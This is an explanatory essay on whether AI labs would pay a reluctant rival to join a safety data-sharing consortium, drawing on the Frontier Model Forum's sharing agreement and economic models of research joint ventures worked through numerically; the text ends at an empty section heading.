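# Paying a reluctant AI lab to join a safety data-sharing consortium: what models of research joint ventures predict

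## What would the lab be joining, and what counts as a side payment?

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities and record failures in use. Some of this information would help competitors, because models from different companies can have the same weaknesses. For example, a prompt that gets one model to write attack code may well work on another. A safety data-sharing consortium is a group of developers that pools these test results and failure records. Membership is voluntary, so a lab can refuse to join.

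Suppose five labs pool their data, and a sixth, which has a capable model and many test results, stays out. The five can't use its results, so one of them considers paying it to join. Whether the offer makes sense depends on what the sixth lab would give up by joining and how well it would do if it stayed out.

### The data, and what sharing them can cost

Evaluation data are the test sets, methods and results that show what a model can do or how it misbehaves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, under which the developer might send a government the evaluation's design, its results and any robustness tests, along with a description of the model and the plans for reducing the risk. The developer scored only 50% for information sharing because its wording, which relied on "may" and "aim to", committed it to little. An incident record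 describes a failure, a misuse or a near miss involving a model, including what the model did, who was using it and which safeguard failed.

A rival's safety team can run a shared test on its own model, or fix a vulnerability before anyone exploits it. Outside researchers and government testers can use the same material. New tests are more useful than old ones, which become too easy as models improve. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that many public cybersecurity benchmarks are close to saturation, meaning that so many models score near the top that the scores provide little information. A lab with harder tests therefore has something the others may want.

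Competitors seem to share little of this information on their own. A survey in *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, found little evidence that developers pass flaw reports to their rivals, even when the rivals' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Researchers who find a problem often have to fill in a separate form for each company, and if they tell only one, competitive incentives may keep that company from telling the rest.

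Legal exposure is a recurring explanation for why firms hold back information. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, describes companies burying the findings of their own investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The evidence for this comes from cyber insurance, and extending it to AI is a prediction, though a reasonable one. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that a developer that knows of a risk but has no fix yet has strong reasons to keep quiet unless it has a safe harbour, a legal promise that disclosure will not count against it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that antitrust law limits what competitors may tell one another and that contracts can restrict what a firm may pass on.

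A record of a near miss can also damage a lab's reputation, even if no court ever sees it, and a company that reports problems openly can look worse than one that stays silent. A score on a difficult hacking test shows competitors how far a lab has got, and the choice of tests may reveal which abilities the lab expects its next model to have. As a partial remedy, the workshop participants proposed sharing higher-level insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Contributing also takes staff time, because somebody has to remove customers' details from a record, explain the context and answer questions about it. The contributing lab bears all these burdens, while the benefit goes mostly to the labs that receive the data.

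### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, runs the closest existing arrangement to such a consortium. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the announcements listed in the Forum's *Publications*. In 2023, companies also promised the White House that they would "work toward" sharing information about safety risks with one another. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gives credit for that promise only when a company shares information beyond what it publishes anyway.

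All the Forum's members signed a sharing agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards. Examples include jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its developer has forbidden, and data poisoning, which corrupts the material a model learns from.
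- Threats are attempts to break into models or tamper with them, including who may be behind an attack and what route they take.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and autonomous action by the model itself.

In June 2026 the Forum's members were still Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its director, Meserole, testified that all six were parties to the agreement.

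Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to produce evaluation datasets, as well as guidance on how models should answer requests in biology and cybersecurity that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The update does not specify how much was shared or by which firms, and the judgement that the exchange made models safer is the Forum's own. An outsider cannot work out from the update what a seventh firm's data would add.

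Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments for learning and prevention. Incident reporting is formal notice to a public authority after an event that meets a set definition, usually because the law requires it. Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it, led by the affected developer's own staff.

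Near misses and other minor events will often fall below the threshold for a formal report, and the Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary channels suit them better. It also warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a reporting duty, because firms would then limit what they share. The Forum adds in its slides of the same title (2026) that it has no part in mandatory reporting. So the agreement would cover a lab's records only to the extent that they revealed a vulnerability, a threat or a capability of concern, and a lab that joined would not be agreeing to hand over its incident log. A model's escape from a test environment would presumably be covered, but a chatbot's bad medical advice probably would not.

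Recipients may use what they get for nine purposes, all tied to safety and security, including running evaluations, strengthening safeguards and planning for incidents. They may also, under one of the nine, generate synthetic training data to close known safety gaps. A rival may therefore use a contribution to train its own models, and the contributor has to trust that the rival does so only for safety. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that sharing quickly loses value once participants fear a regulatory penalty, a competitive disadvantage or legal liability.

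The Forum has since added a common way to rate jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, open for public comment until 21 December 2026, combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide that capability is, how easily an attacker could deploy the technique and how easily someone could discover it. The Forum has yet to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. If they do, members could compare one lab's jailbreak records with another's.

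The Forum describes the agreement as voluntary and as *enabling* its signatories to share, which matters more for the question of payment than any other feature of the agreement. On that description, signing gives a lab permission and legal cover to share but sets no quota. A member that paid a rival to sign might get very little data in return.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum pay to belong, whereas the question supposes that a lab would be paid to join. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, fees from member firms fund the Forum, and an operating board of member representatives oversees its director. A lab also has to qualify for membership. Under the criteria in Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, as they stood in June 2025, an applicant had to show that it could develop or deploy frontier models at scale, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing their risks, and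 have review processes that could delay or stop a release. It also had to commit to supporting the Forum's safety work financially for at least three years. The Forum defined a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms, on a range of benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments, every model that has been in wide use for a year or more.

Some prominent developers, including xAI and the Canadian company Cohere, are not among the six. AI Law Wiki's *News Google MS xAI CAISI Early Model Access May 2026* (2026) lists xAI as one of five frontier labs that give the US Commerce Department's testing centre early access to their models. Their absence doesn't mean they refused to join, since they may never have applied or may not have met the criteria. Labs may also become able to take part without full membership. In its February update, the Frontier Model Forum planned a pilot of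 voluntary sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies".

### The planned standards body

A second organisation may soon exist alongside the Forum. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea, modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. He expected industry to provide most of the money. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

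The body's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it is expected to set standards for pre-release tests, safety incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still undecided. Its membership was also undecided, according to a Chinese-language account by 李, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which adds that the organisers did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry feared that the body would become a barrier to entry. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had already accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and asked who would write the rules.

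No launch had been reported by 6 December 2026. That day, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported a partly overlapping White House plan. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. Auditors and a standards body would both produce more uniform evaluation data and incident records. As reported, neither plan requires labs to share their records with each other.

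No AI lab is publicly known to have paid a rival to join a safety data-sharing arrangement. The Forum's publications and the press coverage of the standards body mention no such payment. A payment inside a private commercial contract would not appear in either, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

### The economists' terms

There is no case to study, so the best guide is economic theory on a related kind of agreement, the research joint venture, in which firms share research, its costs or its results while remaining rivals in the market. The Forum's arrangement fits this definition because its members exchange findings while competing for customers.

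A side payment is a transfer between firms, in money or in kind, made to change a decision about whether to join, stay or admit a new member. It could be cash, computing time, engineers on loan to clean up the newcomer's records, or a promise to cover its legal costs. If the Forum let a lab in without fees and the six members made up the difference, that would also be a side payment, however it was recorded in the accounts. A government grant would not be one, because it does not come from another firm. An ordinary purchase of test data at the market price, with no membership attached, would not be one either.

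The outside option is what a firm would earn if it stayed out while the others went ahead. This can differ a lot from what the firm earns today, because the others' progress changes the market it sells in. Spillover is the share of a firm's knowledge that reaches others without its consent, from 0 (nothing leaks) to 1 (everything does). Some knowledge leaks through published papers, departing employees and the visible behaviour of a patched model.

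To calculate the profits these ideas imply, economists usually assume Cournot competition, in which each rival chooses its output and total output sets the price. They like this model because they can solve it by hand and it still captures how one firm's lower costs reduce another's profit. For example, suppose two firms sell in a market where the price equals 100 minus the number of units sold. A firm with unit cost *c*, facing a rival with unit cost *d*, sells (100 − 2*c* + *d*)/3 units, and its profit is the square of that number. One firm represents the consortium's members and the other represents the lab outside. Both start with a unit cost of 40, and the consortium's research cuts this to 34 for any firm that has all of it.

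| Situation | Member's unit cost | Other lab's unit cost | Member's profit | Other lab's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 40 | 40 | 400 | 400 |
| Lab stays out, spillover 0 | 34 | 40 | 576 | 324 |
| Lab stays out, spillover 0.5 | 34 | 37 | 529 | 400 |
| Lab joins | 34 | 34 | 484 | 484 |

With no spillover, the lab's outside option is 324, below the 400 it used to earn, and joining would gain it 160. If half the knowledge leaks, the outside option rises back to 400 and the gain from joining falls to 84. Suppose that handing over its own records would cost the lab the equivalent of 100 in legal risk, embarrassment and staff time. It would still join if nothing leaks, but if half leaks it would refuse without a side payment of at least 16.

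The example is crude because safety data seldom cut the cost of a unit of output the way a better manufacturing process does, and the lab here brings nothing the member can use. With these numbers, the member would not offer even the 16, since its own profit drops from 529 to 484 when the lab joins.

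## Who pays whom when rivals pool what they know?

In the example above, the member loses by letting the lab in, because a rival with lower costs sells more and pushes the price down. Economists have modelled this choice for many firms, each with something to contribute. In most of their models, any payment would be an entry fee, which the newcomer pays to the existing members. A consortium trying to win over a reluctant lab is instead considering subsidised entry, where the existing members pay the newcomer.

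### A model with equal firms

Bloch's *Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies* (1995) studies firms that form groups to lower their costs and then compete with one another. It finds that the groups differ in size and the outcome is inefficient. Yi's *Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains* (1998) extends the analysis to more general kinds of demand and cost, compares two membership rules, and considers whether payments between firms would change the result.

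The simplest version has *N* identical firms, each holding one unit of know-how that no other firm has. Members of a venture can use everything the other members hold, so each member of a venture of *n* firms has *n* units. Each unit of know-how lowers a firm's unit cost of production by 1. If *c*₀ is the unit cost with no know-how, a member's unit cost is *c*₀ − *n* and that of a firm that stays alone is *c*₀ − 1. Once the ventures have formed, all firms engage in Cournot competition, even with members of their own venture. The price equals *a* minus total output.

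With *N* firms, each one's output is *a*, minus *N* + 1 times its own unit cost, plus the sum of all the firms' unit costs, all divided by *N* + 1. To find that sum, note that a venture of *m* firms lowers the cost of each of its *m* members by *m*, which takes *m*² off the total. The sum of costs is therefore *Nc*₀ − *S*, where *S* is the sum of the squared sizes of all the ventures, counting each lone firm as a venture of size 1. Writing *A* for *a* − *c*₀, output comes to [*A* + (*N* + 1)*n* − *S*]/(*N* + 1). As in the two-firm example, a firm's profit is the square of its output:

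profit = [*A* + (*N* + 1)*n* − *S*]² / (*N* + 1)²

The term with *n* is a firm's benefit from its own lower cost, and *S* is the harm to it from everyone's lower costs, including its partners'. *A* measures the size of the market relative to the savings from know-how.

The table applies the formula to six firms when *A* is 40. One venture forms and the other firms stay alone. Profits are in units of 1/49 to avoid fractions.

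| Firms in the venture | Profit of each member | Profit of each firm outside |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,681 |
| 2 | 2,116 | 1,521 |
| 3 | 2,401 | 1,225 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 841 |
| 5 | 2,401 | 441 |
| 6 | 2,116 | – |

A firm outside the venture always gains by joining. If five firms are in, the sixth can raise its profit from 441 to 2,116 by joining them. Staying out gets worse as the venture grows, because the outsider faces more rivals with low costs. Yi proves that a firm gains whenever it moves to a venture at least as large as the one it leaves. The proof covers a broad class of demand and cost curves, and it also holds when products differ or firms compete on price.

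The members' profits rise until the venture has four firms and then fall. When a fifth firm joins, each of the four gets one more unit of know-how, while the newcomer gets four more. This lowers the newcomer's costs much more than the members', and the members lose more from the stronger competition than they save. With this form of cost, members welcome another firm only if the enlarged venture has no more than (*N* + 3)/2 firms, which is 4.5 in this example.

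### Open membership and the unanimity rule

Outsiders want to join and members may not want them, so the outcome depends on whether members can refuse. Yi models open membership, where any firm that accepts the terms may join, as a game in which all the firms choose a venture at the same time. All six firms end up in one venture. In any other arrangement, a firm in the smallest venture would do better by moving to a larger one. No firm wants to leave the full venture either, because its profit would fall from 2,116 to 441.

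The unanimity rule requires every member of a venture to agree before it forms, so the members can keep others out. In Bloch's version, one firm proposes a group, and the firms it names accept or make a counter-proposal. Once a group has formed, no other firm can join. The first group includes roughly three quarters of the industry, and the remaining firms form a second one.

With six firms, this procedure produces five members and one outsider. Each member earns 2,401, and the outsider has nobody to team up with. Members of a group of four would earn the 2,500 each shown in the table only if the two firms left out stayed separate. Those two would instead form a venture of their own, leaving each of the four with 2,304.

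Refusals like this have reached the courts. In a case Yi describes, Dean Witter, the issuer of the Discover card, claimed that Visa had harmed it by denying it membership. Visa replied that its rules protected its past investments and that admitting Dean Witter would weaken competition between the two cards. Dean Witter won at trial, but an appeals court reversed the verdict in 1994, holding that Visa lacked the market power to harm Dean Witter substantially.

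Yi shows that consumers and society as a whole do best when every firm joins, because all costs are then lowest and output is highest. For example, with four firms and *A* at 6, excluding the fourth cuts the total benefit to consumers and firms by 21.5%.

This result takes the firms' know-how as given. Katz (1986), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, considered firms that agree to share the costs and results of a project before they start it. In his model, industry-wide agreements tend to benefit society when:

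- competition in the product market is weak;
- research would leak to rivals even without an agreement;
- firms are technically able to share a great deal;
- the project is basic research rather than product development.

AI labs probably meet the third condition, because a test set costs almost nothing to copy, but they compete too hard to meet the first. Katz also found that when firms license their results to one another without royalties, they innovate less, even though sharing makes the research more efficient. A lab that had to give every new test to its rivals for free would have less reason to develop one.

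### Can an outsider buy its way in?

If the newcomer gains and the members lose, a payment from one to the others might satisfy everyone. It works when the newcomer gains more than all the members together lose. Suppose that five of the six firms have formed a venture and the sixth wants to join:

| | *A* = 40 | *A* = 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Each member's profit before and after | 2,401 → 2,116 | 961 → 784 |
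| Five members' combined loss | 1,425 | 885 |
| Outsider's profit before and after | 441 → 2,116 | 9 → 784 |
| Outsider's gain | 1,675 | 775 |

At *A* = 40, any entry fee between 1,425 and 1,675 leaves all six firms better off. At *A* = 22, no fee does, because the members would still be 110 worse off even if the outsider handed over everything it gained.

In both markets, entry lowers the price by about 1.43, a member's unit cost by 1, and the newcomer's unit cost by 5. A member therefore earns about 0.43 less on each unit. At *A* = 40, the newcomer was already selling 3 units, so it saves 15 on those sales. At *A* = 22, it was selling less than half a unit, so it saves only about 2. That leaves much less to share out, while the members still lose from the lower price.

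This is why Yi concludes that unrestricted side payments need not bring every firm into the venture. Firms that can pay one another freely will tend towards the arrangement with the highest total profit, and in some markets that arrangement leaves out a weak competitor. Consumers would prefer the full venture, since at *A* = 22 they would gain 1,630 from the sixth firm's entry, almost fifteen times the six firms' combined loss. Governments sometimes push firms together, as in Yi's example of high-definition television in the United States, where three competing research groups merged in 1993 at the strong urging of the Federal Communications Commission.

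With six firms, an outsider can afford to compensate the members only if *A* is above 27.5. With ten firms, the threshold is 184.5, so buying a way in gets much harder as the number of firms grows. In Yi's four-firm example, by contrast, the excluded firm could easily pay, because its entry would cost the three members 63/25 and gain it 99/25.

An outsider can compensate the members more easily when the shared data matter less commercially. This helps with safety data, because evaluation data and incident records probably affect a lab's profits much less than better chips or training methods would. If each unit of know-how saves only a quarter as much, then at *A* = 22 the five members lose 179 and the outsider gains 255, so the outsider could cover their loss with a fee, which was impossible before.

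### Firms with different amounts to contribute

AI labs differ in how much they know about the ways models fail. To see how this changes the result, take two firms with stocks of know-how *L* and *r*, where *L* is the larger. As before, each unit of know-how lowers unit cost by 1. If the firms stay apart, the better-stocked one sells (*A* + 2*L* − *r*)/3 units. If they pool everything, both have *L* + *r*, and each sells (*A* + *L* + *r*)/3. The better-stocked firm therefore gains only if *L* + *r* is greater than 2*L* − *r*, which simplifies to:

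*r* > *L*/2

The weaker firm always gains, because *r* is smaller than *L* and so *L* + *r* is greater than 2*r* − *L*. Pooling therefore benefits both firms when the weaker one has more than half as much know-how as the stronger. If it has less than half, the stronger firm wants compensation.

For example, let *A* = 10, *L* = 4 and *r* = 1. In units of 1/9, the stronger firm's profit falls from 289 to 225, a loss of 64. The weaker firm's profit rises from 64 to 225, a gain of 161. Both firms will agree to any payment from 64 to 161 by the weaker firm.

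Now suppose the data matter less commercially, so both stocks are a quarter as large, with *L* = 1 and *r* = 0.25. The stronger firm loses 11.5 and the weaker one gains 36.3. The payment still goes from the weaker firm to the stronger, because the weaker one still has only a quarter as much data. But the sums are now small enough that other costs can decide whether the weaker firm joins. If legal risk and staff time would cost it 40, it will refuse to join even for free, and the stronger firm, like the member in the earlier example, has no commercial reason to pay the difference.

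When the gap is very wide, no payment between the firms can leave both better off. If *L* = 8 and *r* = 0, the stronger firm loses 352, which is more than the 320 the weaker firm gains.

The same condition applies to a consortium of any size that is considering one outsider. Suppose the members already share a pool of *K*, the outsider holds *R*, and there are *N* firms in all. Before the outsider joins, the figure that is squared to give a member's profit is *A* + 2*K* − *R*, and afterwards it is *A* + *K* + *R*. The members gain if *R* is more than half of *K*. For the outsider, the figure goes from *A* + *NR* − (*N* − 1)*K* to *A* + *K* + *R*, so it gains as long as *R* is less than *N*/(*N* − 1) times *K*. With five members and a pool of 5, this gives three ranges:

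| Outsider's stock | Members | Outsider | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5 | Lose | Gains | Entry fee, if the outsider gains enough to cover the members' loss |
| Between 2.5 and 6 | Gain | Gains | None needed |
| Above 6 | Gain | Loses | Subsidised entry, if the members gain enough to cover the outsider's loss |

In this model, the members could pay an outsider to join, but only if it knows more than all five of them combined. For example, if the outsider has a stock of 8 and *A* is 40, it would lose 1,160 by joining and the members would gain 5,225, so they could easily cover its loss. It is hard to imagine an AI lab having more safety data than all its main competitors combined. In these models, the outsider therefore usually pays an entry fee.

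The calculation assumes that everything the newcomer brings is new to the members. In practice, two labs will have found many of the same jailbreaks. The newcomer's marginal contribution is the value its data add to what the members already hold, and the members gain only if this contribution is larger than the gap between their pool and the newcomer's own stock. If the pool is 5 and the newcomer holds 4, it has to add more than 1. The members could therefore still demand a fee from a well-stocked lab whose records mostly duplicate their own.

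Yi did not analyse unequal firms, but he expected large firms to have a strategic reason to charge small ones disproportionately high fees, and noted that small firms had complained about the fees at Sematech, an American semiconductor consortium. He also warned that members may ask latecomers for more than their fair share of past investments. A fee that looks like reimbursement can therefore be partly a way to keep a competitor's costs high. The Frontier Model Forum's membership fees are weak evidence of whether it wants to exclude rivals, since an organisation without that aim would also need to cover its costs.

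*Complementary Resources and Cooperative Research* (1991) uses a different model and gives another reason why a partner's size matters. Large firms have more incentive to cooperate because they are better placed to profit from the results, yet each firm prefers as small a partner as possible, to limit how widely it must share those results. In the Bloch and Yi model, a small contributor is an unattractive partner because it can use the whole pool as effectively as anyone else. A start-up that could not act on most of the data would be less of a threat.

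### Training data and diminishing returns

In the models so far, each extra unit of know-how has been worth as much as the last. Data usually bring diminishing returns, since the first thousand examples improve a machine-learning system more than the next thousand. *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) includes this effect in a model of two firms that train such systems to cut their costs. A firm with *n* data points has a unit cost of *a* + *b*/*n*^β, where *a* is now the cost with a perfect system. The exponent β is higher for easier learning tasks, on which costs approach *a* with less data.

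When the products compete, each firm wants to pool only if its partner holds more than a certain share of the combined data. That share rises as the products become more alike and as the task becomes easier. Under Cournot competition, the threshold is about 41% when the products are almost identical and β is 1. It falls to a third if the products are only half as close (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical). With constant returns and identical products, the threshold would also be a third, since the partner would need more than half as much data as the firm itself. Diminishing returns therefore raise the threshold for a large firm, because extra data are worth less to it than to a small competitor.

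Some evaluation data may have diminishing returns. The hundredth variant of a known jailbreak, for example, adds little to a lab's defences. But a single record of a new kind of failure can be worth more than all hundred variants, so the number of data points would be a poor measure of the data's value.

### Limiting access instead of charging a fee

In all the examples so far, a newcomer gets either all the pooled data or none of it. A consortium could instead give the newcomer access to only part of the data.

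This can work even when no entry fee is high enough, as in the earlier example of five members and one outsider at *A* = 22. If the outsider hands over its one unit of know-how and receives one unit in return instead of five, each member's profit rises from 961 to 1,024, and the outsider's rises from 9 to 16. No payment is needed, because the members get something new and keep most of their lead. In this example, any exchange works if the outsider receives between about 0.83 and 2 units.

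Tsoy and Konstantinov found a similar result for two firms that bargain over how much data to share, with no money changing hands. The smaller firm shares everything and the larger one holds some back, unless they have similar amounts of data. Under their formula, the larger firm shares only about 1.7% of its data if it has four times as much as the smaller firm, the products are almost identical, and β is 1. The smaller firm still accepts, since even a little more data helps it a lot.

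Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, designed a contract on this principle for firms that compete on the quality of their predictions. Each firm sends its data to a trusted central body. The firm with the most data receives all the pooled data, and each of the others receives just enough to improve in the same proportion. For example, if the extra data raise the largest firm's success rate with customers from 80% to 90%, a firm that had 60% would receive enough to reach 67.5%. Sharing therefore leaves the firms' market shares relative to one another unchanged.

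A test of the contract divided 20,000 hotel booking records from the travel site Expedia among two to ten imaginary firms. Profits rose by 8% in the least favourable case, which had two very unequal firms and an easy prediction task, and by 68% in the most favourable case, which had several similar firms and a hard task. The contract also gave firms little reason to hide data. A single firm could raise its profit by at most 0.038% by reporting less than it had, and if two firms did so at once, each could gain at most about 1.4%.

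Colin-Mourre and colleagues assume that firms' data differ only in quantity, which is reasonable for hotel bookings but much less so for incident records. Withholding safety data also creates a risk that does not arise with hotels. If a small lab receives only some of the known jailbreaks, the others may still work on its models and endanger its users. A consortium could give every member full access to information about dangerous vulnerabilities and limit access to commercially sensitive material, such as detailed capability scores.

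### Sharing new research between unequal firms

The models above concern know-how that firms already have. Other economists have studied ventures that carry out new research and disagree about whether cost differences between partners make cooperation more or less attractive.

In *Why Firms Form Research Joint Ventures* (1997), Röller, Siebert and Tombak considered two firms with different starting costs and products that may be more or less alike. They found that firms of similar size gain the most from working together. In a later version, *Strategic Choice of Partners* (2000), they emphasised the incentive to exclude rivals to gain market power. An efficient firm that shares research with an inefficient one gives up part of its advantage, so it prefers a partner of its own size. The published article, *Why Firms Form (or do not Form) RJVS* (2007), treats differences in size as a disincentive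 to cooperate and cost sharing as an incentive.

Barba Navaretti, Bussoli and colleagues argued in *Information Sharing, Research Coordination and Membership of Research Joint Ventures* (2002) that this leaves out another benefit of a venture, which is that the partners can close one of two laboratories looking for the same thing. In the 2000 version, they pointed out that Röller and colleagues had assumed that both laboratories stay open.

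Their model can be illustrated with the market from the first section, where the price is 100 minus total output. Both firms have a unit cost of 40. Each runs a laboratory that costs 50 and has an even chance of making a discovery that cuts the cost to 34. Outside a venture, each firm keeps its discovery to itself. A venture brings two gains:

- If only one firm makes the discovery, sharing it raises the firms' joint profit from 900 to 968. This happens half the time, so the expected gain is 34.
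- Closing a laboratory saves 50, but the firms give up the chance that the second one succeeds where the first fails. That chance is worth 42, so the net gain is 8.

The venture is therefore worth 42 in total. Now suppose the firms start with costs of 45 and 35, which have the same average. The gain from sharing falls to about 27, because two unequal firms earn more between them than two equal ones and a shared discovery removes the inequality. But the unequal firms also earn more between them if research fails, so they lose less by closing a laboratory, and the gain from closing one rises to 20.5. The total is about 47.6, so the unequal firms gain more from a venture than the equal ones. If research were cheap enough for both laboratories to stay open, the difference in costs would only reduce the gain.

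This result depends on a discovery bringing both firms to the same cost, wherever they started. If it lowered each firm's cost by the same amount, the initial cost gap would not affect the venture's value. Barba Navaretti and colleagues also found that competitors can gain more from a venture than firms with complementary products, because those firms have good reason to share their findings without one.

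In the example with costs of 45 and 35, both firms gain about 23.8 if they split the remaining laboratory's cost equally, and neither has to compensate the other. The stronger firm shares only what the venture discovers, not its existing know-how, and before the venture each firm was equally likely to make that discovery. A consortium of AI labs might likewise avoid arguments over fees by starting with tests that its members develop together and leaving their existing records for later.

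With three unequal firms, the weakest may be left out. In *Endogenous Technology Sharing in R&D Intensive Industries* (2010), either the two most efficient firms form a venture or all three do. Either way, total research spending is lower than under any other arrangement, in line with Katz's warning about innovation. When a lot of know-how leaks out anyway, firms can have different preferences about partners.

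### An outsider that gains little

In the Bloch and Yi model, a firm never turns down free membership, so the model describes a reluctant lab poorly. Belleflamme (1998), in *Stable coalition structures with open membership and asymmetric firms*, showed that this result depends on all firms benefiting equally from the venture. He let some firms make better use of shared know-how than others, and found that some might stay out even when membership was open.

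One of his examples has four firms. Each additional member in a venture lowers the first firm's unit cost by 1, the second's by 3, the third's by 5 and the fourth's by 6. The first firm stays out and the other three form a venture. Joining would cut the first firm's unit cost by 3, but it would also cut its rivals' unit costs by 3, 5 and 6, which would hurt the first firm more than its own saving would help.

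Belleflamme did not consider payments, but subsidised entry would work in his example. If *A* is 50, the first firm would lose 44 by joining, in units of 1/25, and the second would lose 204, while the third would gain 1,376 and the fourth 2,691. Either the third or the fourth could compensate both losers and keep most of its gain. The reluctant firm contributes as much as anyone else but has little use for what it would receive. The same might be true of a lab that already has strong safeguards or whose customers face few of the risks in the records.

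## When would a stronger lab gain by paying a rival to join?

In the Bloch and Yi model, a firm outside a venture learns nothing from it, one firm's accidents don't harm the others, and a firm that shares its know-how loses only its lead. An outsider therefore wants to join, and any payment goes from it to the members. These assumptions may not hold for AI labs. A stronger lab can have reason to pay a weaker one to join if most research leaks out anyway, if the weaker lab's failures damage the whole industry, or if disclosure harms the weaker lab so much that it would otherwise stay out.

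### When most of the research leaks out

In *Partner Selection in R&D Cooperation*, Atallah (2005) modelled three firms that do research to lower their unit costs and then compete by choosing how much to produce (Cournot competition). The price equals 1,000 minus total output, and the firms start with unit costs of 50, 100 and 150. Any firm can lower its unit cost by *x* if it spends 60*x*² on research, so each further reduction is more expensive than the last. At a spillover of 0.2, each rival's unit cost also falls by 0.2*x*.

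Firms that form a venture share all their research, so the spillover between them becomes 1, and they set their research budgets jointly to maximise their combined profit. A firm outside the venture sets its own budget, and it and the venture still receive the usual spillover from each other.

In the sales stage, each firm sells a quarter of this amount: 1,000, minus three times its own unit cost, plus its two rivals' unit costs. Its profit is the square of its sales, less its research spending. If all three firms join, their combined profit is highest when each firm's research yields a cut of

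*x* = (3 × 1,000 − 300) / (16 × 60 − 9) = 2,700/951 ≈ 2.84

Each firm's unit cost then falls by three times as much, or 8.52, and each spends about 484 on research. The spillover doesn't affect these figures because every firm is in the consortium.

The alternative is a venture between the two efficient firms, with the weak firm outside. The table compares the two arrangements using Atallah's equations. Each entry gives the figure with the weak firm outside, then inside.

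| | Spillover 0.2 | Spillover 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak firm's research spending | 212 → 484 | 47 → 484 |
| Weak firm's unit cost | 146.6 → 141.5 | 145.0 → 141.5 |
| Weak firm's profit | 29,912 → 30,891 | 30,954 → 30,891 |
| Efficient firms' combined profit | 127,675 → 127,421 | 127,060 → 127,421 |

When spillovers are low, the weak firm gains 979 by joining and the two efficient firms together lose 254, so all three benefit if the weak firm pays a fee between those amounts to join. At a spillover of 0.9, the weak firm loses 63 by joining and the efficient firms together gain 361, so all three benefit if the efficient firms pay it between 63 and 361.

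The reversal comes from the cost of research. At a spillover rate of 0.9, the weak firm gets nine tenths of the venture's research free without joining. Joining would lower its unit cost by another 3.5 and add about 374 to its earnings from sales, but it would have to spend 437 more on research. The efficient firms want it to join because, while it stays outside, most of their research helps a competitor that pays for none of it, so they spend only 319 each. When all three firms share the research costs and benefits, the efficient firms' unit costs fall by 8.5 instead of 5.4.

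With these costs, the efficient firms want the third firm to join once the spillover exceeds about 0.51, and the third firm prefers to stay out above about 0.83. Between those values, all three firms prefer the full venture, so no payment is needed.

The efficient firms could try to avoid paying by threatening not to start the venture without the weak firm. The weak firm would earn about 44 less with no venture than in the full one, so it would join for free if it believed the threat. But the two efficient firms gain about 196 by working as a pair, so the threat is hard to believe. Atallah leaves the outcome open at high spillovers because it depends on how the firms bargain.

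The sums are also small. The weak firm loses 63, about 0.2% of its profit, so a modest change in the model could eliminate the loss. When Atallah set the firms' initial costs only 5 apart instead of 50, the range of spillovers in which the weak firm wants to stay out became very narrow.

Joint control of research spending is the assumption that matters most. If the members of a venture share everything but each sets its own budget, then at a spillover of 0.9 the weak firm gains 28 by joining and the other two lose 75. The reversal disappears, and the efficient firms would rather keep the weak firm out than pay it to join.

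A data-sharing consortium has no such control. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement sets neither a quota for sharing nor a budget for testing. The planned standards body could fit the model better if it required every member to run an expensive set of tests. A small lab might then prefer to stay out and read whatever the members published.

A spillover above 0.83 is also unlikely for safety data. Labs can free-ride on one another's published tests, but incident records hardly leak unless someone discloses them.

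### When one lab leaks more than the other

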